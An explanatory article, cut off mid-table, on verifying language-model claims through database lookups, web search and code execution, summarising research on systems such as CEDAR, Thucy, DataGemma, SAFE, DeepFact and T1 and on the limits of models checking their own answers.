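# Checking AI Models' Claims with Data Lookups, Code Execution and Domain-Knowledge Rules

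## What does checking a model's claim with tools involve?

Tool-assisted verification means checking what a language model has written against something other than a language model's output, such as a row in a database, a passage in a document, the result of running a short program, or a rule about what can happen in the field concerned. Such checks are useful because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so readers can rarely identify the false ones from the wording.

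A *claim* is a statement in a model's answer that is true or false, or that the answer presents as such. The *verifier* is the whole system that checks a claim, usually a language model with its tools and rules. The *judge* is the language model in the verifier that reads the evidence and gives the verdict. A *tool call* is a single request that the verifier sends outside the model, whether a search, a database query or a program run.

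Here is an invented sentence from an answer about a power station: "In 2024 the 400-megawatt plant generated 4.2 million megawatt-hours, 31% more than the 3.2 million of 2023, because maintenance had improved." (A megawatt-hour is one megawatt of power supplied for one hour.) It reads like a line from an annual report, but the output figure is impossible, the percentage is correct, and the causal explanation may have no basis. No single check would be enough to assess all three.

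### Why rereading the answer is not enough

The easiest check is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is right. But the model checks the answer with the same knowledge, and the same gaps, that it had when it wrote it. If it got the plant's output wrong the first time, it has no better source for the figure when it checks.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models that read both images and text answer questions about medical images, then judge their own answers in a fresh session. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. All six were also more likely to accept a wrong answer of their own than one from another model, even though the researchers hid which model had written it. When the proposed answer was hidden and the model solved the question again, the new attempt gave the same or a compatible error for 79.0% of the answers known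 to be wrong.

We can't assume the 71% holds for a large model reading text, but the same pattern appears in other studies. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much more often an answer was correct once a verifier had accepted it. Models gained least from checking themselves and most from a verifier of a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The problem also occurs in the long reasoning that newer models write before answering. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models working on mathematics and found that over 90% of the reflections after a first candidate answer left that answer unchanged. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%.

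Missing knowledge only partly explains why models fail to correct their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same mistake (that 1 + 1 is 3, for instance) either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, 14 non-reasoning models corrected it 64.5% less often when it was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake closed most of that gap. But moving a mistake into the user's message rarely helped when the models had made the mistake themselves. They caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those mistakes.

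A model can catch some of its own errors, because recognising a fact is often easier than recalling it, for models as for people. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for basketball scores from around 2013, and it gave the right score about half the time. When shown a score and asked whether it was right, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These checks are still too unreliable to settle whether a claim is true. In the same experiments, smaller models that had learned an updated fact went on confirming the old version as well as the new. A second model's errors are also not fully independent of the first's. On stock-market prices, GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but their remaining errors coincided at over twice the rate expected by chance.

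Checking a claim with a tool gives the model information it lacked. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B small artificial tables with one decisive value missing and allowed it one tool call to fetch that value. In 33 of 512 responses, the model skipped the call or otherwise failed to obtain the value, but still gave a definite answer. Bronder then replayed those 33 cases from the point of failure with different tool responses. The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when the response contained a value that undermined it, and kept its answer in all 33 when the value supported it. A response of the same format and length but without the value changed the answer in none of the 33, which suggests that the withdrawals in these cases came from the value and not from the extra turn to think. The evidence in these tables was unambiguous, which is seldom true of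 web pages, and a second model, Gemma 4, never showed the failure because it always made the call.

### The steps of a check

A verifier first splits the model's answer into *atomic claims*, each containing one fact and worded to make sense on its own. For each claim, it then chooses a tool, writes the query or program, compares the result with the claim, and gives a verdict. A mistake at any step affects all the later ones, so splitting the answer correctly is especially important.

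Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, set three requirements for splitting a text into claims. If the original text is true, every extracted claim must also be true. Together, the claims must cover everything checkable in the text. Each claim must also keep enough context to be checked correctly. In their example, John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, defends government regulation. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a verifier might find that he opposes rules on AI or healthcare and reject an accurate sentence. One fact per claim is a working rule, because there is no natural answer to how finely a text should be split. For example, the claim that California banned plastic bags contains the claim that California has banned something, which contains the claim that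 California exists.

In the power-plant sentence, "the plant" must first receive a name from the surrounding answer, and "the 3.2 million of 2023" must grow into a full statement. The parts then need quite different checks:

| Atomic claim | Check it needs |
|---|---|
| The plant has a capacity of 400 megawatts | Data lookup |
| The plant generated 4.2 million megawatt-hours in 2024 | Data lookup, plus a rule on what a plant of this size can produce |
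| The plant generated 3.2 million megawatt-hours in 2023 | Data lookup, plus the same rule |
| The 2024 figure is 31% above the 2023 figure | Code execution |
| Maintenance improved | Data lookup, if the operator's records are open |
| Better maintenance caused the rise | No simple tool |

A *data lookup* fetches a stored record, statistic or passage and compares the claim with it. *Code execution* runs a program and compares its output with the claim. A *domain-knowledge rule* is a condition that correct answers in a field always or nearly always meet. Some verifiers assign the tool by a fixed rule, while others let a language model choose. For example, *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) gives GPT-5.4 a web search, two scholarly search engines and a code runner, with instructions to start with the web and to prefer code for anything it can compute.

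The next step is to write the query or the program. The query for the plant's output has to name the station, the year and the quantity. The program for the percentage needs only one line: (4.2 − 3.2) / 3.2 = 0.3125, or 31% after rounding.

A program can compare two numbers mechanically, but comparing a claim with a passage requires a judge that understands both. For example, if a document gives the station's output as 4.2 terawatt-hours, the judge must know that a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours to see that the document agrees with the claim. This step therefore relies on a language model's opinion again, though the model now has evidence to use.

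### Verdicts and errors

A claim is *supported* when the evidence shows it to be true and *refuted* when the evidence shows it to be false. When the available evidence does neither, the verdict is *not enough information*. In their paper on the fact-checking system *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) stress that this verdict does not imply that the claim is false. They also keep a separate label for conflicting evidence, where credible sources disagree and nothing settles the matter.

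In the power plant example, the percentage is "supported", given the two output figures. The 2024 figure is "refuted", because a 400-megawatt plant could not produce that much even if it ran at full power every hour of the year. The maintenance explanation is labeled "not enough information" unless someone has studied the cause. A reader who trusted the sentence because its arithmetic is correct would be misled.

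Verifiers make two kinds of error. A *false accept* passes a wrong claim, such as the 4.2 million megawatt-hours. A *false reject* turns down a right one, as would happen if a program required exactly 31% and found 31.25%. Researchers report the false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong claims that the verifier accepts, and the false-reject rate, which is the share of right claims that it rejects. Judging a verifier takes both rates, because one that accepts every claim has a false-reject rate of zero.

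*Abstention*, when a verifier answers "not enough information" instead of giving a decisive verdict, avoids both errors but leaves the claim unresolved. Yang's verifier abstained on 6 of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the others, or 91.6% of all 95 if abstentions count as failures. GPT-5.4 without any tools scored 96.8% on the same claims, so tools could hardly improve the result, and claims the model already knows are a poor test of a verifier.

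### From FacTool and CRITIC to current systems

*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) used a different tool for each kind of claim: web search for general knowledge, test runs for program code, Python calculations for arithmetic, and Google Scholar for citations. It extracted each claim, wrote queries for it, called the tool, collected the evidence and compared the claim with that evidence. It had to label every claim true or false, even when it found no evidence.

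The researchers compared FacTool with GPT-4 checking claims without tools after seeing three worked examples. The difference was largest for citations. All the citations FacTool accepted were correct, compared with only 23% of those GPT-4 accepted on its own, although FacTool also rejected about 9% of the correct ones. On general knowledge, the gap was much narrower, with 93% of accepted claims correct for FacTool and 87% for GPT-4. When the weaker ChatGPT served as judge, FacTool did slightly worse on general knowledge than ChatGPT without tools. Good evidence is not enough if the judge cannot reason from it. In one case, the judge rejected the claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States and gave its invention in San Francisco as the reason.

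*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) used tool results to revise a model's answers. The model wrote an answer, queried a search engine or ran its code, wrote a critique based on the results, and revised the answer, for up to three rounds on factual questions. The researchers also ran the loop without the search engine, so the model had to invent its own evidence. On one set of ambiguous questions, ChatGPT's score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 64.3 to 74.9 with search and to 67.3 without it. The score of an older model, text-davinci-003, fell from 58.6 to 58.3 without search. Tools added less on school mathematics, where ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with a code interpreter and to 77.0% without one.

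Both systems followed steps that their designers had fixed in advance, whereas systems from 2025 and 2026 more often choose their steps as they go. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift in how judges use tools. Judges first followed fixed rules, then began to call a tool only when the evidence looked weak, then to let one result determine the next call, and then to run new tests that create evidence. Search and code execution remain the most common tools among the judges surveyed.

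The other change is that researchers now train models in how to check claims, whereas earlier designers wrote the checking behaviour into prompts. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose at each step whether to search, open a page, keep reasoning or stop, within a *tool-call budget* (a maximum number of calls) of 30 per claim. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) trains a model to write questions, search for evidence and reach a verdict together, so that the final success or failure also shapes the earlier steps. These verifiers are more flexible than FacTool, but the task is far from solved for models of this size. OpenFC averaged 70.4% accuracy over six fact-checking benchmarks.

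### What the verdicts are for

A verifier can check a model's answer before the user sees it, as in CRITIC. The user then has to wait for every tool call, and any wrong answer the verifier accepts goes directly to them.

Researchers also use verifiers to score models in an evaluation. Speed matters less there, and the verifier may check a record of actions as well as a text. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks whether an AI agent did its task. In one case, the system found that the agent had saved a different total from the one it had retrieved. A separate component accepts a verdict only when claims already checked against their sources give it enough support.

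The remaining use of the verdicts is in training, where they become, or help to build, the signal a model learns from. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) used one checking pipeline both to prepare training data and to score the finished models. This avoids building a second pipeline, but errors that the pipeline misses in the data can also go unnoticed in the scores. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) goes further and rewards a model directly for claims that a verifier marks as supported. However, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained one small model with five factuality-training methods and found none significantly better on a common benchmark than the original model without that training.

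## How is a claim checked against stored data or documents?

A claim that a power plant produced 3.2 million megawatt-hours in 2023 may be checked against a row in a database or a sentence on a web page. With a database, the hard part is turning the English claim into a query that fetches the right number. A web search almost always returns something, and most of the work is deciding whether the results are relevant to the claim.

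### From a sentence to a database query

*CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025) checks claims in texts that summarise a data set, such as a newspaper article based on a table. It translates each claim into SQL (the standard language for querying database tables), runs the query, and compares the result with the number or name in the text. For example, the news site FiveThirtyEight reported that two fatal accidents involving Malaysia Airlines "this year" were the airline's first since 1995. The article's data include a table of airlines with a column called `fatal_accidents_00_14`. The right query selects that column in the Malaysia Airlines row and returns 2.

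CEDAR first masks the claimed value, because a model given the value may copy it. For example, it replaces "two" with "x" in both the sentence and the surrounding paragraph. When Jayasekara and Trummer left the number in, the model wrote a query that began `SELECT 2 AS fatal_accidents` and searched only for a row where the count was already 2. That query can return only 2 or nothing, so it could not return the true figure if the article were wrong.

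The model then receives the masked sentence, the paragraph and a description of the table, and is instructed to come up with a question whose answer is x and write the SQL for it. CEDAR runs the query and checks whether the result is within roughly a factor of ten of the claimed value. If it isn't, CEDAR treats the query as wrong and tries again, moving from cheap methods to expensive ones. Once a result passes this check, CEDAR rounds it to the precision of the claim and compares the two. A result of 3.140 therefore agrees with a claimed 3.1 or 3, but not with 3.143. Rounding also keeps the 31% in the power-plant example from being wrongly rejected.

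Names need a looser comparison than numbers, because people abbreviate and misspell them. CEDAR converts the claimed name and the retrieved one into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures their similarity. If the similarity is above 0.7, CEDAR treats the query as plausible, and if it is 0.8 or higher, CEDAR treats the claim as correct.

A single attempt can fail when the model's query writes an entry differently from the table. CEDAR can then use an agent, a model that chooses its own steps and may run several queries. In one example, an article put American wine consumption at 84 glasses per person a year. The agent searched the country column for "United States" and found nothing. It then listed the values in that column, found "USA", corrected the query, and got 84.

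The agent never sees the claimed value, but after each query it is told whether the result was close, too high or too low. This helps it repair a bad query, but also gives it a target to aim for. A query on the wrong column would still be reported as close if it happened to return a result near the claimed value.

### How well CEDAR finds wrong claims

Jayasekara and Trummer scored CEDAR on how well it finds wrong claims. Precision (P) is the share of flagged claims that were wrong. Recall (R) is the share of wrong claims that CEDAR flagged, so a recall of 89.6% means a false-accept rate of 10.4%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R).

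| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggChecker, 392 numerical claims | 59.7 | 89.6 | 71.7 | 47.9 (AggChecker) |
| TabFact, 100 numerical claims | 87.9 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 79.3 (TAPEX) |
| WikiText, 50 textual claims | 33.3 | 100 | 50.0 | 30.5 (TAPEX) |

The AggChecker claims come from newspaper articles, Wikipedia and summaries of developer surveys, so they are close to real use. On these claims, CEDAR caught nine in ten of the wrong ones, but four in ten of its flags were false alarms. On textual claims, it caught every wrong one but raised two false alarms for each real error. An editor who rechecks every flag may accept that rate, but a program that deletes flagged claims automatically would delete many true ones.

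Checking the 392 claims cost $18.12 in model fees, or just under five cents each. When CEDAR had to combine several tables, checking cost about three times as much as it did for the same claims on a single table, but accuracy did not fall. On 20 Wikipedia claims, F1 fell only slightly, from 94.7% to 88.9%, when the table and the text used different units.

The margins over earlier systems are large, partly because the models are newer. The AggChecker system, which shares its name with the test set, dates from 2019. TAPEX found none of the wrong claims in the AggChecker data because it turns the whole table into text before reading it, and the tables were too big for that.

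### Two assumptions behind the verdicts

CEDAR takes a query result close to the claimed value as a sign that the query is right. This is based on earlier research into Wikipedia corrections, which found that wrong numbers are usually close to the true ones. If so, a result a thousand times the claimed value probably means that the query counted the wrong thing. Jayasekara and Trummer credit this signal with much of CEDAR's advantage over two ordinary prompts for writing SQL, which scored an F1 of 24 on the AggChecker claims. But those prompts ran on GPT-3.5, while CEDAR could call GPT-4o and GPT-4, so the comparison does not isolate the signal's effect.

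The test is also weak where a wrong query is most likely, because the columns of a table often hold figures of similar size. Suppose a claim correctly gives the plant's 2023 output as 3.2 million megawatt-hours, but the query fetches the 2022 figure of 3.3 million by mistake. The result is close enough that CEDAR accepts the query and then rejects the true claim because 3.3 is not 3.2. With counts as small as the two air accidents, a query that fetched nearly any column of single-digit numbers would pass.

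When a claim is wrong by a wide margin, for example because it confuses millions with billions, the correct query returns a figure far from the claim, so CEDAR discards that result and tries again. If no query returns a figure close to the claim, CEDAR rightly marks the claim as incorrect. But each retry is another chance for a faulty query to return a number near the claimed one, which biases the check towards accepting the claim.

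CEDAR also assumes that a claim is correct, and marks it so, if no method produces a query that runs. Jayasekara and Trummer compare their system to a spell checker, and the rule suits that purpose because an author does not want a warning on every sentence that the table doesn't cover. The rule is dangerous for checking a model's answer, because an invented statistic could pass if the table has no column for its subject. A query for a missing column fails to run, so the reader would see the same label as on a confirmed claim. Claims that CEDAR cannot check should instead be marked "not enough information". The published precision and recall scores cannot show how much the default matters, because they do not separate the claims that CEDAR confirmed from those it could not check.

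### Verifiers that find their own tables

CEDAR must start with the table that a text describes. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) removes that requirement and gives its verifier a set of databases with no description of their contents. One agent surveys the databases, another answers questions about their tables and columns, and a third writes and runs SQL. A stronger model, GPT-5, directs these three agents and gives the verdict with the queries that led to it.

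Thucy reached 94.3% accuracy on a TabFact test of about 2,000 claims, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier system. Its accuracy was still 93.7% when its three assistants ran on the weaker GPT-4o-mini. However, GPT-5 was the lead model in both runs, while the best earlier system used GPT-4 Turbo, so Thucy's design does not explain all of the improvement. The result is not comparable with CEDAR's 86.6 on TabFact, which is an F1 score on 100 selected claims. TabFact also gives each claim a single small Wikipedia table, so it hardly tests Thucy's ability to find the right table. *ClaimDB* (2026) offers a harder benchmark, with claims that depend on several tables and millions of rows.

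The queries Thucy prints may be more useful than the score, because anyone who knows SQL can rerun them. Seattle's City Attorney wrote that property crime and violent crime had fallen in 2024. Thucy searched the police department's records, about 1.5 million rows, and judged the claim "inaccurate" because property crime had risen from 40,951 to 41,220 incidents and violent crime from 5,435 to 5,477. Theologitis and Suciu reran the query and got the same counts from the city's public dashboard.

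A number in the text can be wrong even when the query behind it is correct. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes whole reports from databases and cites a query for each figure. One of its developers checked 50 figures by hand. The query was right for 94% and the checker was unsure about the rest, but only 86% of the figures faithfully reflected the table the query returned, and 10% did not. A verifier can catch these mistakes with little extra work by rerunning the cited query and comparing the numbers.

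### Official statistics beside the model's own figures

Most chatbot answers do not come with a table to check them against. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked all answers against one very large store, Data Commons, which is Google's collection of public statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and national census offices. They trained two sizes of Gemma, Google's family of small open models, to write a short question next to each statistic in an answer. A program splits the question into a variable, a place and an operation such as a ranking or a comparison, then fits these parts into a fixed query template and fetches the value. The reader sees the model's figure and the official one together. Google released the models as DataGemma.

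The researchers tested the method on 101 questions. The model's own figure was right in 5% of cases for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one, while the figure from Data Commons was right in about 58% for both. The Data Commons figure is therefore the better one to show a reader, but a mismatch with it is a poor reason to reject the model's figure. Data Commons returned a figure for 114 of the larger model's statistics. The model was right on about 19 of these, and in 8 of those 19 cases the Data Commons figure was not. A verifier that rejected every mismatch would have rejected those 8 correct statistics.

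The official figures were seldom wrong. When Data Commons lacked the exact statistic, its interface often returned a related one, which led to wrong figures in 21% to 27% of cases. In another 7%, the model's query did not match the sentence it had written. About three quarters of the queries returned no data, mainly because Data Commons did not hold the data set. Its coverage is much thinner outside the United States.

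Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tried fetching the tables first and having a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, write its answer from them. About 99% of the numbers it cited agreed with the tables, but only 72% to 76% of the conclusions it drew from those numbers were correct. In one case it took a median age of 35 as evidence of a large population of young professionals and families. A lookup can confirm the median age, but that figure does not show how many young professionals or families there are.

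In September 2025, Google released a server that lets any AI agent query Data Commons through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside data. Developers therefore no longer need a specially trained model like DataGemma. Shah (2025), in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, says the server is meant to reduce false statements by anchoring models in real statistics. Moscoe (2026), in *Access public data insights faster*, announced a version hosted by Google, so users no longer have to install anything. The agent still has to choose the right statistic, however, and Moscoe's announcement gives sample questions but no accuracy figures.

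### Searching the web: SAFE

When no table covers a claim, the usual source is the web. In 2024 Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Researchers routinely compare later verifiers with it. SAFE splits an answer into atomic claims and drops those it classifies as irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a model writes and runs five Google searches by default, then decides whether the results support the claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer when the steps ran one after another.

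Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowdsourced human raters on about 16,000 facts and found that the two agreed 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It also cost about a twentieth as much as the raters. The paper described such performance as "superhuman". VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reported an objection from Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticizes inflated claims, that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

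The raters also had less to read than SAFE, which could search the whole web. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that the facts came from a set of model-written biographies, and Zhao and colleagues note that the raters of those biographies had to rely on preset Wikipedia pages. A rater who has only the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty cannot confirm that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, although the film's own page would show it. If the 100 disagreements were typical, the raters mislabeled about a fifth of all the facts (76% of 28%). Labels with that many errors can't show whether SAFE is better than a careful person.

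In a fairer test by Zhao and colleagues, three people with full internet access rated each of 786 facts from the same kind of biography. SAFE agreed with the majority rating 84.5% of the time. The researchers' own verifier, BAFE, agreed 89.3% of the time, though it searched Wikipedia first and ran a single Google search only if that failed. SAFE's five searches often returned the same pages, and the researchers suspect that the extra results made its judgments less accurate.

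Song and colleagues criticise how SAFE chooses which claims to check. Its relevance step discards some claims that a search could settle, and its splitting step produces "facts" such as "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place". People who compared lists of claims from SAFE and the rival VeriScore preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. That comparison left out SAFE's relevance step, which might have removed some of the useless claims, so it shows that the splitting is poor but not how poor SAFE's final list would be.

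Search results seldom contradict a claim. Song and colleagues had people read the search results for 320 claims from model answers. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. The results for the other 42% were inconclusive, often because the claim was too vague or because no page mentioned one part of it. VeriScore and several later verifiers label both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so the label seldom means that the evidence contradicts the claim.

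### What came after SAFE

Newer verifiers have improved only a little on SAFE for short, general claims. *MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) lets a model alternate between searching and reasoning, and keeps the evidence it finds for later claims about the same people or events. With GPT-4o running both systems, the macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for true and for false claims) rose from 0.76 with SAFE to 0.80 with MERMAID on one benchmark, from 0.76 to 0.77 on another, and from 0.74 to 0.77 on a third.

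The gap is much wider on claims from long research reports, which AI agents now write by combining many papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 621 such claims. With GPT-4.1, SAFE got 55.9% right. It recognised only 41% of the supported claims, because it reads the short extracts on a results page, and the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a whole paper. The paper's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, summarises each document it finds and then runs follow-up queries about the details that decide the claim. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1, at a cost of $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% with GPT-5.

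Some of that advantage may come from how the team made the labels. Specialists with doctoral-level training, working alone in their own fields, judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly. Huang and colleagues then showed them verdicts from AI verifiers, with evidence, and let them revise their labels. After three rounds they judged 90.9% of the hidden claims correctly, so the labels clearly improved. But DeepFact-Eval supplied the verdicts in two of those rounds, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be biased towards its interpretation of the evidence. On two older benchmarks that DeepFact-Eval had no part in labelling, its verdicts matched the original labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time, which suggests that most of its lead is real.

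The other line of work aims to check claims with fewer searches. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to group related claims and search only for groups that contain a claim it has low confidence in. The trained model needed about 3 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE, and its macro-F1 score was about 10 to 12 points higher. Neither system is a safe filter, since SAFE accepted about 65% of the unsupported claims in the two test sets, and EAVer accepted 42% in one and 36% in the other.

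### What a match proves

A successful lookup shows that a claim matches one source on one date, under one reading of the claim's wording. For example, a power plant's operator might report gross output, while a regulator's database gives net output, which excludes the power the plant itself uses. A claim that the plant generated 3.2 million megawatt-hours could match one source and contradict the other, even if both sources are correct.

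Most verifiers assume their sources are reliable. For example, Theologitis and Suciu treat the databases they give to Thucy as reliable. This is reasonable for a police department's count of its own reports, but less so for the citations in a research report. Huang and colleagues point out that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or picked because it agrees with the writer. In any of these cases, a citation check would still find that the claim matches the paper.

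Outdated sources are especially hard to guard against because they are genuine and were once correct. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and online platform rules in which the right answer had changed. One example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. They took questions that a model answered correctly unaided and added one outdated document. With the document added, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

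Models gave up more of their correct answers when the prompt told them to follow the document. The share rose from 30% to 66% for Llama models and from 37% to 75% for Qwen models. These models were answering questions, not judging claims, but a judge told to go by the evidence is in much the same position. Telling the judge to trust its own knowledge instead would bring back the gaps that the lookup was meant to fill.

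Dates alone do little to help a model recognize that a document is outdated. Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old document twice, giving as today's date first a day when the document was still valid and then a later day when it was not. The answers barely changed. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. A verifier should therefore tell its judge when a document stopped being valid, as well as when it was published. The verifier has to find that end date elsewhere, because an old page rarely includes it. Its author could not know when the guidance would change.

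The claim also needs a date, because a statement such as "The park has a Madagascar zone" may be true one year and false the next. *PASS-FC* (2025) describes a verifier that attaches a time span to every claim and uses the date of the check to interpret phrases such as "three years ago". It accepts a claim only if the evidence covers the entire span.

Some sources change within hours. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked the AI summaries that Google places above its search results against the pages they cited. The study excluded 25 summaries, containing 248 claims, on subjects such as the weather and school closures, because the cited pages could have changed before being saved and the verifier might then have marked an accurate summary as wrong. Databases change too. Seattle updates its crime records almost daily, so a copy from another month might not show a rise as small as 42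 violent crimes in a year.

CEDAR checks only the masked value in a claim, so a match does not confirm the rest of the claim. In CEDAR's airline example, the article refers to accidents "this year" and calls them "the first since 1995", but the column's name indicates a count for 2000 to 2014. The query would also have returned 2 if one of the accidents had happened in 2005, so the match does not confirm either phrase.

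Theologitis and Suciu tested Thucy on a news report that violent crime in "downtown Seattle" had fallen by 36% between the summers of 2024 and 2025. Thucy defined "downtown" as three neighbourhoods, then tried adding a fourth. It found no fall close to 36% and labelled the claim inaccurate. The researchers then measured by distance from the central library, and the result varied with the radius. Violent crime had risen from 30 incidents to 37 within half a kilometre, but had fallen by 22% within 0.7 kilometres and by 4% within 1.5 kilometres.

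The figure had come from a local business association, which had defined downtown as the police department's M sector. The news report had left out that definition, which was needed to check the claim. When Theologitis and Suciu submitted the claim with the definition included, Thucy counted 105 incidents in the summer of 2024 and 67 a year later, a fall of 36.19%, and marked it "verified". The neighbourhood query had also missed many incidents because about half of the neighbourhood entries in the data are blank. Thucy did not detect this problem, but Theologitis and Suciu did because they could read the SQL.

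## How is a claim checked by running code?

A data lookup works only when someone has already recorded the answer. Much of what a model writes has no such record because the model worked it out itself, as with a growth rate, a solution to a physics problem, or a function that sorts a list. A verifier can check such claims by running a program, and there are four main ways to do this.

| Use | What runs | What the verifier compares | What a pass establishes |
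|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing a number | A short calculation | The result and the claimed figure | The figure follows from the inputs and formula used |
| Testing a program | The model's program, on chosen inputs | Its outputs and the expected outputs | The program works on those inputs |
| Rerunning an analysis | Statistical code, on the original data | The statistical result and the claimed finding | The data give that result under that method |
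| Checking a formal proof | A proof checker | The proof and a formal statement | The formal statement follows from the accepted axioms |

### Recomputing a number

The one-line program for the power plant's 31% rise tests only whether the result follows from the inputs, so it passes even though one of the plant's two output figures is impossible.

Small models need help even with that step. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on checking calculations that added and subtracted three to ten three-digit numbers. Half the calculations had the right result, and half had a wrong result within 5% of it. The model's accuracy fell as the calculations grew longer when it checked them in words, but fell much less when it wrote Python code and ran it.

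The paper also gives a theoretical reason. Suppose a model must check equations of the form a + b = c, where a and b are below M. Memorising which equations are true requires storing an amount of information that grows with M³, while calling a calculator requires storing none. This argument treats addition as a list of unrelated facts, but a model that had learned to carry digits would not need a list. The experiment is better evidence because it shows that the tested model had not learned the procedure reliably.

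In T1, a small model writes 64 solutions to a problem, then four Python programs to check each solution. It learned to write these programs from examples by a larger model, GPT-4o-mini. T1 keeps a solution if at least one of its four programs prints "True". A separately trained copy of the small model then scores the solutions that remain. T1 adds up the scores of all remaining solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

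On MATH500, a set of 500 hard mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-1B with T1 beat the larger Llama-3.1-8B, partly because it had several attempts at each problem and the larger model had only one. Comparing T1 with and without its programs shows their effect more clearly. The programs added 5.2 percentage points on MATH problems with a one-billion-parameter scoring model and 4.0 points with an eight-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, they added 2.7 and 1.5 points. They helped most in algebra, number theory and counting, but scores fell in geometry and on the hardest of the five difficulty levels.

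Kang and colleagues also counted the errors on all 32,000 solutions that the billion-parameter model wrote for MATH500:

| Error | Scoring model alone | With programs |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts, of 23,386 wrong solutions | 4,179 (17.9%) | 1,948 (8.3%) |
| False rejects, of 8,614 right solutions | 1,930 (22.4%) | 2,216 (25.7%) |

The programs halved the number of false accepts. They could not reduce the number of false rejects, because a program in T1 can remove a solution but cannot restore one that the scoring model gave a low score.

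In one example, a program caught a wrong answer that the scoring model missed. The problem was to find x if half of 3x − 9 is x + 37. The solution doubled 37 to get 374 instead of 74, and concluded that x was 383. The scoring model marked every step correct. The program solved the equation from scratch, got 83, and printed "False".

In another case the program rejected a correct solution. The answer was 3√3/4, or about 1.299. The program divided 27 by 16 as decimals before taking the square root, so its result was a decimal. It then tested whether this decimal had the same form as the exact expression 3√3/4, which it did not. A comparison that allowed for a tiny rounding difference would have accepted the answer.

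T1 also retrieves facts instead of relying on the model to recall them. For questions on health, economics and history, it fetches three Wikipedia documents and has the model check whether they contradict any statement in the solution. Statements the documents do not cover count as correct. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 34.1% in health, from 40.0% to 44.7% in economics and from 27.3% to 32.7% in history. With documents that GPT-4o wrote for each question, accuracy reached 43.0% in health and 38.7% in history, but stayed the same in economics. Better documents would therefore help, though the GPT-4o documents also gave the small model some of GPT-4o's knowledge.

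### Comparing an answer with a reference answer

In science and mathematics benchmarks, each question usually comes with a reference answer. The verifier only has to check whether the model's answer is equivalent, but this can be hard when the two are written differently. Simple matching programs may mark 2*2 and 4 as different, and language models make mistakes with long formulas.

Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, trained a four-billion-parameter model for this job and gave it a Python interpreter and a unit converter. They first showed it short examples of successful tool use, then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. A correct verdict scored 1 point, plus 0.5 if the model had used a tool. A wrong verdict scored 0 if the model had used a tool and −0.5 if it had not. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of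 verdicts reached with a tool from 76.9% to 90.0%, so access to an interpreter was not enough until the model had learned to use it well.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
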